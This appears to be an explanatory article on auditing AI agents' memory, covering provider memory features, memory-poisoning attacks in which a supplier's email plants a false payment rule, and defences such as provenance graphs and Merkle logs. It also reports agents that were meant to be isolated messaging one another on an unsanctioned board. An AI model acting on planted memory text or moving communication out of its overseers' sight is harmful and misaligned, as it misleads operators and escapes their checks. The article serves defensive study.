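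Cloudflare's `recall` call returns an answer that a model has composed from stored memories, plus a list of candidate entries with scores. The sample code in Cloudflare's guide passes the answer to the agent and discards the candidates. The agent then works from text that may match no stored entry, and the operator can't reconstruct that text afterwards unless the application saved it. Saving the exact text is easier with Google's design, because the developer's program inserts the retrieved memories into the prompt and can save them at the same moment.

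Even a perfect record of reads would not explain the payment. If session 40 opened both the finance department's rule and the sentence about Delta Parts, the log would list both but not show which one the agent acted on.

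## The case for memory that the provider keeps and summarises

Plain files and managed stores both depend on somebody reading them. A firm can give an employee that job, but most people who use a chat assistant just want it to remember facts such as that they are vegetarian, and they won't search folders or compare versions to check. Providers offer to keep, sort and secure the memory themselves and show the user a short summary. Google let users connect Gemini to Gmail and Google Photos in January 2026, and Woodward (2026) called this an answer to "a top user request" in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* promises that users will spend less time repeating themselves.

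A short summary may serve an audit better than a full archive if it is the only thing anyone opens. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* read the assistant's account of him and found that it had confused some of his interests with experiments he had run in Gemini. Few people would search months of transcripts for evidence of that mistake. Memory kept by the provider is also simple to correct. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user corrects once for every later conversation. If the notes were on twenty separate laptops, somebody might have to correct the name on each one.

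The provider can also protect the store in ways that most users wouldn't manage alone. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers to memory, even on request, and it leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. For organisations, Anthropic encrypts the stored entries, whereas Claude Code doesn't encrypt its local transcripts.

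A smaller memory might also improve the agent's work. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which one model playing the video game Pokémon Red kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while another kept nine files and won four badges. These were two different models, so the number of files may not explain the difference in badges.

The argument for summaries depends on people opening them. OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures in their guides on how often users do, and a journalist testing a new feature reads more attentively than most users.

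### What the four assistants keep

ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions written by the user. The older version of memory, which some users can still choose, keeps saved memories as a list of separate items. The newer version continually updates a broader summary, and users can fix errors in it by typing a correction or highlighting a passage. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the original source. A Sources panel below some replies shows chats, memories, files or emails that contributed.

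Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes Gemini's two main settings. Keep Activity saves chats to the user's account, and Memory lets Gemini build a profile from them. Without Keep Activity, chats disappear after 72 hours and Gemini can't form memories. Users can also enter facts and preferences for Gemini to keep, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

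In November 2026 Google began showing users the profile itself. Gemini generates a list of the main details, sorted by category, and users can rewrite or delete any line or describe a change in words. A separate history shows what changed and when. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*, in Tom's Guide, reports that its reviewer could use it on a free account.

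Claude used to combine a user's chats into one summary, refreshed every 24 hours, and some Enterprise customers still have that version. Since August 2026 it has saved short files on separate topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Claude Cowork, which carries out office tasks such as preparing a budget, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a mistake from a casual chat can end up in a work document.

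The new design makes deletion harder in one respect. In the older version, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary within 24 hours. Now the topic files stay until the user deletes them separately.

Microsoft says that users of the Copilot app for personal accounts, updated in August 2026, can list their saved memories and delete any of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, keeps saved memories, custom instructions and details it infers from past chats. It displays "Memory updated" when a user asks it to remember something, which gives the user a chance to object before the next session. But Microsoft also says that Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones, so the wording the user approved may not last.

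The assistants differ most in what happens when a user switches memory off or deletes a chat.

| Assistant | What the user can read | Effect of switching memory off | Effect of deleting a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary or a list of saved memories; sources for some replies | Past chats stay; if the user turns off references to chat history, details drawn from it go within 30 days | Separate saved memories stay |
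| Gemini | A generated summary and its change history; saved facts | Gemini learns nothing new, but existing details stay | Gemini stops drawing on the chat; effect on existing details not stated |
| Claude | Each topic file | Pausing keeps all entries; resetting deletes them all | Topic files stay |
| Copilot, personal | A list of saved memories | Saved memories stay | Not stated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A list of saved memories | Saved memories stay; inferred details go after 30 days | Saved memories stay; inferred details go within seven days once every chat that mentioned them is gone |

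Turning a feature off and on again can also bring material back. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot restores deleted inferences if a user turns chat-history personalisation off and then on again within 30 days. ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats that remain.

### What a summary can't settle

Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer pastes the Delta Parts email into a personal chat assistant, which stores the false rule that the supplier's invoices need no purchase order. The buyer opens the summary and finds only a line about working in purchasing, which is correct and needs no fixing. OpenAI says that its summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. So the buyer can't tell from the summary whether the assistant has stored the rule.

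The summary is also a derived entry, so the model that wrote it may have added mistakes. To check a line, the buyer would need the records it came from. AI Engineer notes that Khemani, whose assistant wrongly listed a visit to Turkey, could see that the claim was false but couldn't inspect the raw profile in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI now provides an editable summary, but describes it as a high-level view.

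Users can't reliably audit an assistant's memory by asking it what it remembers. For an older version of its consumer app, Microsoft tells users to ask "What do you know about me?" and to ask again after a change to confirm that it worked. But the model generates each reply from whatever reached its context, so the reply may leave out an entry that still exists or include a claim that no entry contains.

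Illingworth describes telling a research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work and then forgetting the instruction. For months the tool left out preprints and reports he would have wanted, without producing an error. He found the instruction by reading the memory file, and he says that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed it. This is one person's experience, but it is a useful warning that rules can cause omissions the user has no reason to ask about.

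Users also can't predict what a session will receive, because OpenAI gives no rule for the choice. It says that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a reply and doesn't search the chat history every time. The Sources panel appears only after the reply, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's guide also describes no way for ChatGPT app users to save the exact text that the model receives.

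Finding every copy is difficult too. To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, the user may have to check the summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, files and connected apps. Deletions can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The user can't tell from the settings alone when the last copy has gone, and only tests can show whether deleted material still influences replies.

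Even a good change history can be lost along with the entries it covers if only the provider keeps it. Gemini's history would show that somebody edited a line about the user's job on Tuesday. But if a fault erased both an entry and its history, the user would have no record of their own that the entry had existed. The change notices that Amazon's managed store can send would provide such a record.

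### A hosted store can still be open

These problems come from what the provider chooses to show. A provider can run a store on its own servers and still expose the records. Users can read the stored text itself in Claude's topic files, and data exports include it. Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers, though users can't confirm that from the list alone. On paid plans Claude can also search past chats, so a sentence that appears in no topic file can still enter the context. Those searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, so users can at least see that one took place. Local storage doesn't guarantee openness, as the database behind Codex's handbook shows.

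Microsoft 365 Copilot goes further for organisations. It stores memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, which also holds work email. Each memory is a contact card, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on a Microsoft security blog. Administrators can find these cards with eDiscovery, Microsoft's search system for legal and internal investigations, and can export or delete them. If the buyer had used this version, the manufacturer could search the mailbox for "Delta Parts" and read any entry that mentioned it, including details that Copilot had inferred from chats.

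Administrators' searches still don't cover custom instructions, and the audit log doesn't record memory actions. Administrators can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers, and retention policies and legal holds don't apply to memories. If the buyer deleted the false rule before anyone searched, the manufacturer might never learn it had existed. In August 2026, a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) listed a feature, planned for release in September, that would preserve earlier versions of memories for investigations.

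Microsoft's accounts of deletion also differ. Its administrator guide says that inferred details disappear within seven days after the user deletes every chat that mentioned them. According to davidrobbins, deleting a prompt and its response does not remove memories derived from that conversation. An administrator who needs to be sure can search the mailbox again after the seven days.

### Memory in an employee's own account

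An employer may not have access to a memory store that its employee can use. Gemini's summary is available only to people signed in with a personal Google account, according to India TV's *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool*. If the buyer keeps the Delta Parts rule in such an account, the manufacturer can't search for it, export it or delete it, and may not know that the account exists. The buyer can also take the account, with the rule in it, to their next job. The manufacturer is still responsible for any invoice that the buyer approved on the assistant's advice.

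Work accounts give the organisation more control, sometimes by taking it away from the employee. On a work or school account, the administrator controls Gemini's saved activity and users can't delete their chats, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic leaves memory off for Team and Enterprise customers until an owner turns it on. Owners can't open a member's memories in the app, but the organisation's data exports include them. Because Anthropic doesn't log members' edits, each export shows only the current text. The manufacturer would need to compare regular exports to notice that an entry had changed.

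An owner who discovers a false memory should also export the data before turning memory off. Disabling Claude's memory for an organisation immediately and permanently deletes every member's entries, including any that would explain what went wrong.

Both companies restrict memory for some regulated customers. OpenAI disables its newer memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with public-sector agreements, custom data-retention agreements or agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

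For most firms, the practical choice is to provide work accounts and require staff to use them for anything that affects payments, contracts or customers. Searching personal accounts would be a poor substitute, because their memory may also hold details of an employee's health problems or family arrangements. If the buyer has already used an assistant through a personal account, the manufacturer can ask to see any entries about Delta Parts, but it must rely on the buyer to find and show them.

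## The case for tracing and testing memory as well as reading it

Suppose the manufacturer's operator can open every entry in the store and finds the sentence "Invoices from Delta Parts need no purchase order". The operator can't tell from the wording where the claim came from, whether anyone has edited it since session 12, or whether the agent would pay an invoice because of it. People who favour tracing and testing argue that an auditor needs records and experiments to find out, whatever kind of store the firm uses.

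*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. If session 40 pays a Delta Parts invoice, the false entry may explain the payment, but it gave the firm no good reason to pay.

### A graph from the email to the payment

A derivation graph records which items went into making which others. Each item is a node, and an arrow leads from a source to whatever an agent or program made from it. For Delta Parts the graph is a short chain:

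```
supplier's email → line stored in session 12 → nightly summary → payment in session 40
```

A reviewer who follows the arrows backwards from the summary reaches the email and learns that both copies of the claim rest on one source. The reviewer can then follow the arrows forwards from the email to find everything that needs correcting, including the payment. That list matters for deletion because deleting only the original passages was not enough in tests for *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026).

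Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, use such a graph to decide what an agent may do. When the agent writes an entry, their software records which earlier items were in its context and gives each of these parents a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence. In the simplest version every parent gets a weight of 1, and in another a second model estimates the weights. Each entry also has a trust level, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside. A new entry inherits its level by this rule:

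$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

Here *c* is the new entry, *P_c* is the set of its parents, *w* is a parent's weight and *τ* is a threshold. The term in brackets equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Since higher numbers mean less trust, the entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose influence on it exceeds the threshold.

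Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the email has level 3 and a weight of 0.9 in the stored line. The line then also gets level 3. If the line has a weight of 0.6 in the nightly summary, the summary gets level 3 too, however many harmless entries it condenses. When session 40 proposes a payment based on the summary, the software can block the payment. The agent may still use the summary to answer a question about Delta Parts, because the restriction covers only sensitive actions.

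### How a Merkle log reveals tampering

An intruder could edit the graph itself, for example by changing the recorded source of the Delta Parts line from the supplier to the finance department. A Merkle log makes such a change detectable by combining hashes, the short fingerprints that Anthropic's managed store uses to catch conflicting edits. Changing one letter of a text gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

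For a log of four records, the software first computes a hash of each record, *h₁* to *h₄*. It then joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

*H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If the Delta Parts entry is record 2 and somebody alters it, *h₂* changes, which changes *h₁₂* and then the root. An operator who saved the earlier root will see the mismatch. Anyone can recompute the root from record 2, *h₁* and *h₃₄*, so the operator needs only those three to check that the record is in the log. In a log of a million records, the same check takes about 20 hashes.

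The operator has to keep a copy of the root somewhere else, because anyone who controls the whole log could alter record 2 and compute a new root that matches.

In MemLineage, each record in the log is a hash of an entry's identifier and its digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature covers the entry's text, parents and trust level. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, which helps investigators but can conflict with a request for erasure.

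A proof from the log shows that a particular record entered it before the operator saved the root, but not that the record is true. If session 12 stored the false sentence, the log would preserve it unchanged. A proof for one record also doesn't show that every write reached the log, so MemLineage loads only entries with a valid signature and proof. In a survey they don't claim is exhaustive, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records, so operators may struggle to find these protections in existing products.

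### What MemLineage blocked

Ouyang and Hou compared an unprotected agent, an agent with signatures and a Merkle log but no derivation graph, and the full system. They simulated three kinds of memory poisoning attack, using a fixed script in place of a language model. All three attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Signatures and the log stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer added the entry, while the full system stopped all three. Because the script runs the same way every time, the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would work in practice.

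Another of their tests closely resembles the Delta Parts case. In one session, the agent read a vendor's document and stored a summary under the user's identity. In a later session, it received only the summary and proposed sending an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted because it was signed with the user's key and no link to the document remained. The full system kept the link and blocked the email.

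Ouyang and Hou repeated this test with live models. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with it. GPT-5.4 mini sent it in 2 of 10 trials without protection and in none of 10 with it, and GPT-5.2 never tried to send it. The samples are small, so even GPT-5.3-Codex's result with protection is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%.

A purchasing agent must use some of what suppliers write, so a rule that blocks every action near outside text would make it useless. Ouyang and Hou therefore let the operator name the sources that may authorise each detail of an action. For example, a trusted bill may supply the recipient of a transfer, but a note from outside may not. In 13 simulated cases that mixed trusted and outside material, the blanket rule allowed none of the legitimate actions. Ouyang and Hou's rule allowed nine of them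 and still blocked every value that the attacker had supplied. The manufacturer could likewise specify that only the finance department may waive a purchase order, but someone would first have to label the firm's sources. In the live banking tests, the trusted details came from the benchmark's own answers.

Missing links are a more serious weakness. By default, MemLineage treats an entry as fully trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. If the software never recorded the email as a parent, the false rule would look as reliable as an instruction from the user.

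Long chains can have the same effect. In one of the paper's scenarios, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3, so the warning disappears. A summary that a program rewrites every night could reach that point within a week. The operator can block sensitive actions that rely on entries without recorded parents, but in the paper's analysis this also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had stored directly.

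### Good work from an agent that remembers little

An agent's good performance is weak evidence about its memory. For the benchmark *MemAudit*, first released as MemProbe, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a skill, a past event or a liking for blunt feedback. The users asked an agent for help with ordinary tasks that could bring up these facts but did not name them. A model then tried to reconstruct all 1,550 facts from what the agent had stored, and another model scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

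The model worked once from the whole store and once from the five items that the system's own search returned for each fact.

| Kind of memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from whole store | Recovery from five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Full transcripts | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
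| Entries managed by a trained model (Mem-T) | 99.9% | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The agent without memory did its tasks as well as the others, so task success couldn't show what a store contained. The agent's search often fails to find information that is in the store (the gap between the last two columns), so someone who reads the whole store can't assume that the agent will use what they find there.

Mem-T scored low for a different reason. Its store averaged about 480,000 characters, too many for the model that had to read it all at once. An auditor who gives a large store to a model should therefore split it into portions.

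One-off events were the hardest to recover. With five items, they scored between 0.23 and 0.35, compared with about 0.73 for preferences about how the agent should help. Ma and colleagues explain that a system may keep an event but lose its connection to what followed. An exception for one urgent delivery from Delta Parts would be a one-off event.

The users were simulated, so the correct answers were known in advance, which no operator can expect of a real store. The scoring also relied on models. When people checked whether a user had revealed a fact, they agreed with the automatic judgement in 71 of 86 cases. The benchmark measures how much information a store has lost but doesn't count the false entries it has gained.

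### Whether the history supports an entry

DerivAudit is a method for finding false additions in stored entries by checking them against the earlier conversations. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, applied it to 400 entries that two memory-writing programs had produced from public collections of long conversations. They first compared each entry with the passages the writing program had cited. They then added as many as 12 more passages, found by keyword search in the part of the conversation that preceded the entry.

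An entry passes only if the evidence supports every part of it. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. Two model instances labelled each part, and another resolved their disagreements without knowing which had given which answer. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels in it.

The cited passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of entries in one collection and 51% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of those entries. An auditor who checks only the recorded sources would therefore reject many sound entries. A derivation graph built from a model's own citations would probably have many gaps, even without an attacker.

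Between 17% and 21% of entries remained unsupported after the search. In one case, the conversation was about a woman who hoped to start a sports academy and had a supportive social network. According to the stored entry, she was already building the academy and her network was supporting that work.

Liu and Zhao then tested whether a model could keep unsupported entries out of a store. They used 391 entries, 313 with support and 78 without, and counted both the unsupported entries the model accepted and the supported entries it rejected.

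| Model | Check | Unsupported entries kept | Supported entries thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Cited passages only | 84.6% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | More history | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen | More history, each part checked | 76.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma | Cited passages only | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma | More history | 76.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | More history, each part checked | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama | Cited passages only | 83.3% | 5.4% |
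| Llama | More history | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama | More history, each part checked | 88.5% | 2.6% |

Without any check, 20% of the stored entries would lack support. The most effective check, in which Gemma examines each part, would lower that only to about 13.5%. These models are therefore useful for rescuing entries with poor citations but weak at keeping out false ones.

Plausible fragments seem to be part of the problem. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of false combinations when the history contained believable pieces of them, and at most 10% when irrelevant text replaced those pieces. But when Liu and Zhao checked more closely by asking the models to confirm four additional true statements, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93% to 3%, while Qwen's barely changed.

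Rewriting can also damage an entry that was sound at first. By the fourth round of consolidation, the time of an event had changed in 70% of Gemma's entries, and its status as planned, uncertain or done had changed in 78%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting.

A stored entry can match its source in the history and still be false. If the supplier's email said that no Delta Parts invoice ever needs a purchase order, the stored line would pass the check, and somebody would have to consult the firm's purchasing policy to catch the error. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gave the program that writes memories read-only access to the agent's working environment, so that it could look things up before storing a lesson. The agents then scored higher on two benchmarks. A similar program at the manufacturer could search the finance department's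 records for the exemption and find none.

### Changing one entry and nothing else

To find out what an entry does, an operator can run two copies of the agent that differ only in that entry. Both copies get the same model, instructions, tools and task. Model output varies, so the operator repeats each version many times and compares the rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{pays} \mid \text{entry present}) - P(\text{pays} \mid \text{entry absent})$$

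For Delta Parts, the task would be to handle an invoice without a purchase order, using a dummy payment tool that moves no money. Suppose the agent pays in 12 of 50 runs with the false rule and in 1 of 50 without it. The rule's estimated effect is then a 22 percentage point increase in the payment rate. A third version with a corrected rule, such as "All Delta Parts invoices need a purchase order", would show whether correcting the entry works better than deleting it.

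If the operator removes only the line from session 12, both copies of the agent still receive the claim through the nightly summary, and the test makes the entry appear harmless. The operator should first use the derivation graph and a text search to find every copy of the claim.

Removing an entry may also let another load in its place, which could change the result. An auditor can isolate the effect of the entry's wording by putting a neutral sentence of similar length in the same position, or see what deletion would do in practice by letting the normal loading rule choose a replacement.

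Liu and Zhao ran a controlled version of this test. They gave a model a correct entry, a distorted one or none, and kept the rest of its context the same. Across three models, a distorted entry raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing a correct entry that the question required raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. They chose questions whose answers depended on the entry, so the results show how much damage one entry can do but don't measure the typical effect.

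### What to test, and at what cost

Signatures and hashes add little delay. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7 milliseconds, compared with their estimate of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a typical model call. Large logs may be slower, because generating a proof took 18 times as long with 256 records as with 16, although the number of hashes in a proof only doubles. If that trend continued, one proof in a log of a million records would take more than a second, so proof generation would need to be improved before a large firm relied on it.

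Model calls cost far more, and extra calls don't always help. In one of Liu and Zhao's comparisons, Qwen caught 61% of unsupported relations when it judged each entry whole, but only 29% when it checked each part separately, which took more than twice as many calls. Behavioural tests can require even more calls. Testing a store of 10,000 entries with fifty runs without each entry would take half a million runs. The manufacturer could limit the tests to entries that affect payments, load in every session or derive from outside material.

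Rare failures take more runs to detect. If 50 runs produce no wrong payment, the true rate could still be about 6%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 runs without a failure.

A behavioural test also covers only the situations someone chose. An operator who has never seen the Delta Parts rule has no reason to test an invoice from that supplier, so reading the store remains the best source of test cases. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, adds questions about facts the user never mentioned and questions built on false premises. For the purchasing agent, these could be an invoice from an unknown supplier and a message that wrongly claims finance has waived purchase orders. The operator should keep all these cases and rerun them whenever the model, the loading rule or the consolidation program changes.

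## Does the visible list show everything that is stored?

Reading, tracing and testing all start from an enumeration of the store. It is complete when it covers every item from which text could reach a later session. If *S* is the set of all those items, and *L₁* to *Lₙ* are the lists an operator can obtain from different places, the condition is:

$$S \subseteq L_1 \cup L_2 \cup \dots \cup L_n$$

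The operator can read the lists but never *S*, the full set of stored entries, so they can't tell from a single list what it omits. Comparing it with a second list from another source can reveal a gap, because any item that appears on only one list needs an explanation.

### Where copies escape the list

In the Delta Parts example, an accurate list of stored notes could still omit the copy of the false rule that reaches session 40.

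| Where a copy may be | Why a list of entries may omit it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The software files them as conversations | The transcript folder or session list, including scripted runs |
| Summaries | A background program may write them somewhere else | Everything the consolidation program has written |
| Search indexes | They contain fragments or numerical codes made from entries | Search results for a phrase that someone has corrected or deleted |
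| Caches (temporary copies kept for speed) | They expire without anyone deleting them | The expiry time, and the cache itself if the operator runs it |
| Subagents' notes | Each helper agent may have its own folder | Every subagent's folder |
| Other users' scopes | A list shows only what the person asking may see | The same list from an administrator's account |
| Places outside the declared store | The agent can write wherever its tools allow | Every location to which the agent has write access |

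The last row is the hardest to check, because no memory product lists entries stored in places it doesn't manage. The purchasing agent might type "no purchase order needed" into the comment field of the Delta Parts supplier record and read it weeks later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in the cache of a software package repository. To find such entries, an operator therefore has to check the agent's permissions as well as its memory settings.

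### Entries that nobody asked for

ChatGPT has created most memory entries without being asked, so users can't check the whole list against their own requests. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. The researchers searched these copies for calls to ChatGPT's memory tool and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users.

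Only 84 of those entries followed a message containing words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". The researchers counted the other 96% as saved by ChatGPT without a request. A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways, such as "from now on, answer in German", so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes.

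Dash and colleagues also report that 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and that 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned these labels. In a sample of 100 entries, two people's labels matched each other 88% of the time and the model's 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure.

These studies show who started the saving. Users could open a list of saved memories, so the findings don't establish that ChatGPT hid the entries. But a user who requested only a few of the entries has no independent record of what should be on the list, and probably won't notice if an entry is missing.

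### What ForgetMeNot found

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) compared the visible list with what assistants could be led to reveal. They tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including a birth date, an income, a medical condition and a recent promotion. The values were plausible but rare, so a correct answer was unlikely to come from a model's general knowledge.

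In the main test, the invented users mentioned these facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing an email or planning their finances, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In a second version, they pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". The study, including its deletion tests, consisted of about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

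To measure storage, the researchers deleted the chat history, left memory on and looked for each attribute in three ways. They inspected the visible memory page if there was one, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute by name. An attribute counted as stored if any method revealed it.

The table gives the results of the main test as shares of the 83 attributes. The figures for targeted questions are the share on the visible page plus the published gap, and Replika's total is derived from the published average for all five assistants.

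| Assistant | Visible page | General question | Targeted questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

On average, targeted questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more attributes than the visible page. ChatGPT's page showed 33 attributes, but the page, general questions and targeted questions together revealed 67. For Claude, general questions revealed only five attributes, while the page listed 21.

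Claude's page and the targeted questions each revealed 21 attributes, but the three methods together revealed 26, so five attributes came up in Claude's answers without appearing on its page. For ChatGPT, eight attributes appeared on the page or in a general answer but never in a correct answer to a targeted question. Someone auditing either assistant would therefore need to read the page and ask targeted questions.

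Copilot's visible page showed 39.8% of attributes when the pasted text contained memory phrases, up from none without them. This suggests that the page mainly lists what Copilot takes as a request to remember, while facts mentioned in passing could still come up in answers. Gemini's page stayed empty even with these phrases, although targeted questions revealed 42.2% of attributes. The average gap across the five assistants rose to 25.5 points when the phrases were included.

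### How much of the gap is hidden storage?

A correct answer shows that a fact survived somewhere, but not where. Jarin and colleagues had deleted the chats, but information drawn from them may last longer. After a user turns off ChatGPT's references to chat history, that information can take up to 30 days to be removed. If the same delay applies to deleting chats, some of ChatGPT's answers may have come from material already due for removal. An auditor would still want to know about that material, since it could be used in a session in the meantime, but it would be weaker evidence of a permanent hidden store.

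Some attributes can also be guessed or inferred. A visible home address reveals the user's country and region, so an agent can name the country without a separate entry for it. Guessing is unlikely for most attributes because their values are rare. Gemini also gave no correct answers to targeted questions after complete deletion in the main test, so guesses probably explain little of its gap.

Targeted questions got ChatGPT to reveal 71.1% of attributes at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers contained the correct value. The researchers ran each test three times for each invented person, and one correct answer seems to have been enough to count an attribute as revealed. The higher figure can therefore make an assistant's recall look more reliable than it is. If an operator asks about an entry only once, the answer "I don't know" is weak evidence that the entry isn't stored.

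For the same reason, even the combined total may be too low. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot directly, it answered that it did not have the user's birth date, but it gave the date in one of their adversarial tests. They did not include the adversarial tests in the storage totals. Questioning also cannot detect a stored entry that never affects an answer.

Grading errors probably account for only a small part of the gap. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the true value and matched the human labels for 99% of 500 sample answers. The errors add up, however, because an attribute counts as found if even one answer is marked correct. If an attribute got six answers, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly marked correct, it would have about a 6% chance of being counted by mistake, which could add a few points to the gap.

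The average gap is harder to interpret because it combines three assistants that displayed some entries with two, Gemini and Copilot, that displayed none in the main test. Everything those two revealed in their targeted answers counts towards the gap. The average gap for the other three was 13.6 points. The test accounts also lacked the option to manage Gemini's memories, so Gemini's result of zero visible entries may not apply to accounts that have its memory summary.

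Several of the products changed during or after the study. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing its list of saved memories with the continually updated summary. It started with paying users in the United States and promised the change to free accounts over the following weeks. Jarin and colleagues mention deleting items under "saved memories", which suggests that their accounts still had the old list for at least part of the study. Claude's old summary, which Anthropic replaced in August, dropped the contents of conversations when they were deleted, so Claude's low total may partly reflect successful deletion.

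The percentages therefore describe particular free accounts in the summer of 2026, and two invented people are too few to show how much results vary between users. The results are still good evidence that a consumer assistant's memory page can be incomplete, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its own summary is complete. The study didn't test local files or managed stores for businesses, where an operator can compare more lists.

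### A reconciliation procedure

An operator can check a memory store much as accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statements, where comparing the two often reveals errors. The operator uses markers, which are harmless invented facts, each with a code that appears nowhere else. For the purchasing agent, a marker could be "The spare stapler is in cabinet QZ-7F31", because it can't affect a payment.

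1. Plant a different marker through each route by which text can enter the store, such as a chat, an email the agent reads, a subagent's task and another user's account. Separate codes will show which route each copy came from. In chats, ask the agent to remember one marker and mention another only in passing, since Copilot's page showed attributes only in the version with memory phrases. Keep a dated record of the markers outside the store, along with a few codes that nobody plants.

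2. Let any background consolidation run, then list the store by every available route. Depending on the product, these may include the visible page, the API, the files on disk, a database query, a data export and an administrator's search. Save each list with its date and the account that requested it. Exports deserve particular attention because they can show individual writes, as they did for Dash and colleagues. But their method relied on memory calls made during a conversation, and it may miss what ChatGPT's newer background process writes.

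3. Compare the counts from the different routes, then compare the entries themselves, because two lists of 21 can contain different items. Also check each total against the previous one:

$$N_{\text{now}} = N_{\text{before}} + \text{created} - \text{deleted} - \text{merged away}$$

If Monday's list had 412 entries and the log since then records 30 created, 5 deleted and 9 removed by merging, the list should now have 428. If it has only 425, three entries are unaccounted for. The calculation has to include merges because they can shorten the list without the user deleting anything. Microsoft, for example, combines related Copilot memories this way. If the product doesn't record merges, the operator can only compare the text of the two lists.

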